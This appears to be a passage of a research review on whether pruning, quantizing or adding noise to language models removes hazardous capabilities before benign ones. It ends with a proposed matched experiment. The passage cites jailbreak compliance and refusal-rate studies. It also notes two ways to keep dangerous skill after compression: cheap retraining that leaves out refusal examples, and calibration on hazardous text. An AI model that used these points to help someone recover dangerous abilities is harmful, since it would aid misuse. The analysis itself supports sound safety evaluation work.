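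Toxic remarks require no expertise, so these results don't show what happens to hazardous capabilities. But any test that counts harmful answers can lead to the same mistake. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids it by separating coherent refusals, incoherent output and coherent harmful answers. Pruning sharply worsened the models' safety once it had removed between 30 and 50% of the weights. After 4-bit rounding, only 1.9% of responses were incoherent.

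Refusals and general ability often change independently. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with the originals. In nine versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, fell by less than two points or rose. However, this similarity is a poor measure of expertise, so the versions that refused less may not have been able to give much dangerous help.

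von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, found practically no correlation (−0.04) between safety and general performance across 17 combinations of model and compression method. When they removed half the weights with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B lost three-quarters of its score on mathematical word problems but none of its safety score. Qwen2.5-7B lost only an eighth of its mathematics score, but 23% of its safety score. The safety score combined refusing misuse, resisting attempts to get around refusals, and answering harmless requests.

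Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated why the direction varies. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B was given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each request. It went on to produce harmful content for 18.0% of the requests when intact and 24.2% after 4-bit rounding. In another test, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals) when intact and 34.8% after rounding. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

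Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual versions moved the results by several points in either direction, but the average changes were only +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the original rounding errors gave estimated effects in the opposite direction in both models, though neither estimate was statistically significant alone. Random damage of this size therefore seems to have no consistent effect on refusal, and each quantized model has to be tested separately.

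Heavier damage may have more consistent effects. All four model families that Dhoka and colleagues pruned refused unsafe requests less often. A score that counted both refusals of unsafe requests and answers to harmless ones was still among the most robust of the study's six measures. After correction for chance, the pruned models kept 29 to 64% of that score but at most 7% of their scores for mathematics and function calling, which requires correctly formed commands.

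An answer that sounds dangerous may be wrong. Wang and Bagci found that when damaged models made mistakes, they usually still wrote fluent text in the requested form, and that their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. A judge who checks only whether the model complied would therefore count a recipe as harmful even if it didn't work.

Some harm-related behaviours are also easier to separate from general ability than others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights chosen for their role in particular behaviours. This isolated refusal and the production of harmful answers fairly well, but in Llama, the ability to detect a harmful request declined together with trivia recall and coherent writing. Because the pruning was targeted, uniform damage might not separate even refusal as cleanly.

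### Rare knowledge

There is no direct test of whether hazardous capabilities fail first, so the case that they do relies on more general findings. The simplest argument is that hazardous expertise is rare in training data, and damaged models tend to lose rare answers before common ones.

Rarity has a real but fairly small effect. Wang and Bagci measured the share of their ability that models kept, averaged over all levels of damage. This share was 17 points higher for the most common quarter of answers than for the rarest quarter. It differed by 33 points between the tasks with the largest and smallest answer margins, and by 42 points between choosing an answer and writing it twice. A model could therefore easily lose a common fact that it holds weakly before a rare one that it holds firmly.

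It's also unclear how rare the knowledge in hazard tests is. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long keyword from the correct answer to each WMDP question appeared in the collection of hazardous texts that accompanies the benchmark. It found matches for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidental. Models probably learned much of what they need for the cybersecurity questions from other sources, some of which may be common.

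In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. Those 20 tended to be more basic, so a damaged model might still answer them correctly after it starts failing the rest.

Even if all hazardous expertise were rare, that would be no reason to expect damage to remove it first, because plenty of harmless expertise is equally rare. A doctor with a puzzling patient and someone trying to make a toxin may both need facts that appear in only a few documents. Wang and Bagci warn that compression could remove uncommon diagnoses from a medical model while its average score stays high, although they didn't test this.

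Damaging a model and testing it predicts which facts it will lose better than the frequency of the answers does. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, a fact's survival under random damage had a median correlation of 0.58 to 0.71 with its survival under compression, depending on the method. The correlation for the answer's frequency was 0.23 to 0.37. Researchers could test hazardous facts the same way instead of guessing from how rare they are.

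### Benign prerequisites

A hazardous skill also can't outlast a benign skill that it needs. To write a program that exploits a flaw in other software, a model must be able to read and write code. If damage removes that ability, the model can't write the exploit either.

The decay formula makes this easy to see. Suppose an attack requires a coding skill with a fragility exponent of 0.5 and some further expertise with an exponent of 1.5, and the two fail independently. The share of the attack skill that remains at damage of strength h is

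exp(−0.5h) · exp(−1.5h) = exp(−2h)

The attack therefore has an exponent of 2. It must decline faster than coding, because it loses everything that coding loses and more.

But this argument compares the attack only with the skills it needs. An exploit doesn't require French poetry or medieval history, so a damaged model could lose either and still write the exploit. The argument also doesn't imply that the attack would fail before other specialist skills that build on the same foundation. Repairing the flaw may take the same coding ability and just as much further expertise, in which case it would also have an exponent of 2.

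It can also be hard to tell which abilities a skill depends on. The patient KF, for example, learned normally despite having very little short-term memory. A language model might likewise answer a question about a dangerous technique by reproducing a sentence from its training data, without the understanding a person would need to work out the answer.

A lost prerequisite may also come back with retraining. After Dhoka and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, it kept about 35% of its original score on average across the six capabilities, without correction for guessing. A short round of retraining raised this to 83%. Most runs with this model fit on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, but anyone seeking harmful help could leave these out.

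### Projects with many steps

The remaining argument is that serious harm usually requires a long project, in which small drops in reliability at each step compound. If damage lowers a model's success rate from 98% to 90% per step, its chance of completing 20 independent steps without a mistake falls from 67% to 12%.

The pruned models in *UniComp* fit this pattern, though less clearly than the published averages suggest, because those averages aren't corrected for guessing. Von Rad and colleagues report that after Wanda removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. The table shows the share of each score that remained at the same level of pruning, with the MMLU figures corrected for guessing.

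| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 43% | 90% |
| Word problems (written) | 25% | 87% |
| Harder mathematics (written) | 25% | 56% |

Scores on the mathematics tests fell more than MMLU scores in both models, but Qwen's score on the word problems fell only slightly more. The models also had to write out their solutions to the mathematics problems, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

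Wang and Bagci compared noise with pruning and found that longer tasks don't keep a stable place in the order in which capabilities fail. Pruning methods run sample text through the model to determine which weights to keep, so the person compressing the model can change that order by changing the text. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with mathematics and science questions, a pruned Llama model's score on word problems rose from 36.9% to 55%. In principle, someone could use hazardous text in the same way to preserve a hazardous skill.

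A damaged model that usually fails at a whole project can still give plenty of useful advice about parts of it. In the example with 20 steps, the model still gets any single step right 90% of the time, so a person who knows 17 of the steps and asks only about the other three would get three correct answers 73% of the time. Someone who can tell when an attempt has worked could also keep trying. Ten independent attempts at the whole project, each with a 12% chance of success, would give a 73% chance of at least one success. Retrying takes little effort in an attack on software, where a computer can often check the result, but laboratory work is expensive to repeat.

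Benign projects can be just as long, and compounding errors would then ruin them just as early.

### What the damage would cost

Suppose hazardous skills really are fragile, with an exponent of 2, while a common benign skill has an exponent of 0.5. These figures are invented, but the formula then fixes how much of one skill remains when damage has reduced the other to a given level:

benign share kept = (hazardous share kept)^(benign exponent / hazardous exponent)

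Damage of strength 1.15 cuts the hazardous skill to a tenth and leaves 0.1^(0.5/2), or 56%, of the common skill. It also cuts harmless expertise with an exponent of 2 to a tenth.

| Hazardous skill kept (exponent 2) | Benign skill, exponent 0.5 | Benign skill, exponent 1 | Benign skill, exponent 2 | Benign skill, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 56% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
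| 1% | 32% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The hazardous skill fails before the common one here, but a model that has lost almost half of its common skills would be a poor product. To keep 90% of the common skill while cutting the hazardous one to 10%, the hazardous exponent would have to be about 22 times the common one, not four times. Harmless expertise with the same exponent as the hazardous skill would decline equally at any level of damage.

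Targeted methods do much better on this measure. REX, for example, removed most of the targeted knowledge and left knowledge of unrelated subjects almost intact, but it harmed knowledge of adjacent subjects.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle the question with existing methods by pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one from the same field. For example, they could pair a question about making a virus more dangerous with one about treating a rare infection. The two answers should be about equally common in training text, and the intact model should have similar answer margins on both questions. A third set of questions, about common knowledge, would show how much the damage affects ordinary users.

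Matching removes any effect of rarity or small margins, so the experiment would also need an unmatched sample of hazardous and benign questions. If the damaged model failed the hazardous questions first in the unmatched sample but not in the matched one, rarity or small margins would explain the difference. If it failed them first in both samples, something else about hazardous knowledge would have to be responsible.

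Specialists should first remove the harmless questions from the test. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes a model that scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions. If that model lost all its dangerous knowledge but answered the harmless questions as well as before, it would still score about 30%, five points above guessing.

Hazardous and benign questions should use the same answer format. With the exponents that Wang and Bagci measured, damage that left 10% of the score on questions with written answers would leave about 22% on multiple-choice questions about the same knowledge. If the hazardous questions needed written answers and the benign ones were multiple-choice, hazardous knowledge would wrongly appear more fragile. Multiple choice is the better format to start with, because researchers can compare the probabilities of the options, and a refusal can't be mistaken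 for ignorance.

The damage should include random noise, pruning and quantization, each at six to eight doses ranging from a barely noticeable loss to a nearly complete one. Text used to guide the compression should favour neither group of questions. Each dose of random damage needs several runs, because in Kaya's experiments, random errors of equal size changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points.

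A few hundred questions would be enough to detect only a large difference. With 300 independent questions in each group and true accuracy near 50% in both, the measured accuracies would differ by chance by up to about eight points in 95% of comparisons. Researchers should also record the results for each matched pair, because many answers can change while average accuracy barely changes.

Tasks with many steps need the same kind of matching. In cybersecurity, one task could require a model to break into a simulated network and another to find and repair a fault in it, using the same tools and about the same number of steps. Researchers would score each step as well as the final result, to see whether the model can still carry out useful parts of the attack when it can no longer complete the whole attack. Biology is harder because checking a complete dangerous procedure would itself be dangerous,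 so researchers would have to use harmless procedures of similar length instead.

The last step would be to retrain the damaged models briefly on ordinary text and repeat every test. If the hazardous skills recovered as quickly as the benign ones, the damage would offer little protection against anyone able to retrain the model, even if the hazardous skills had failed first.
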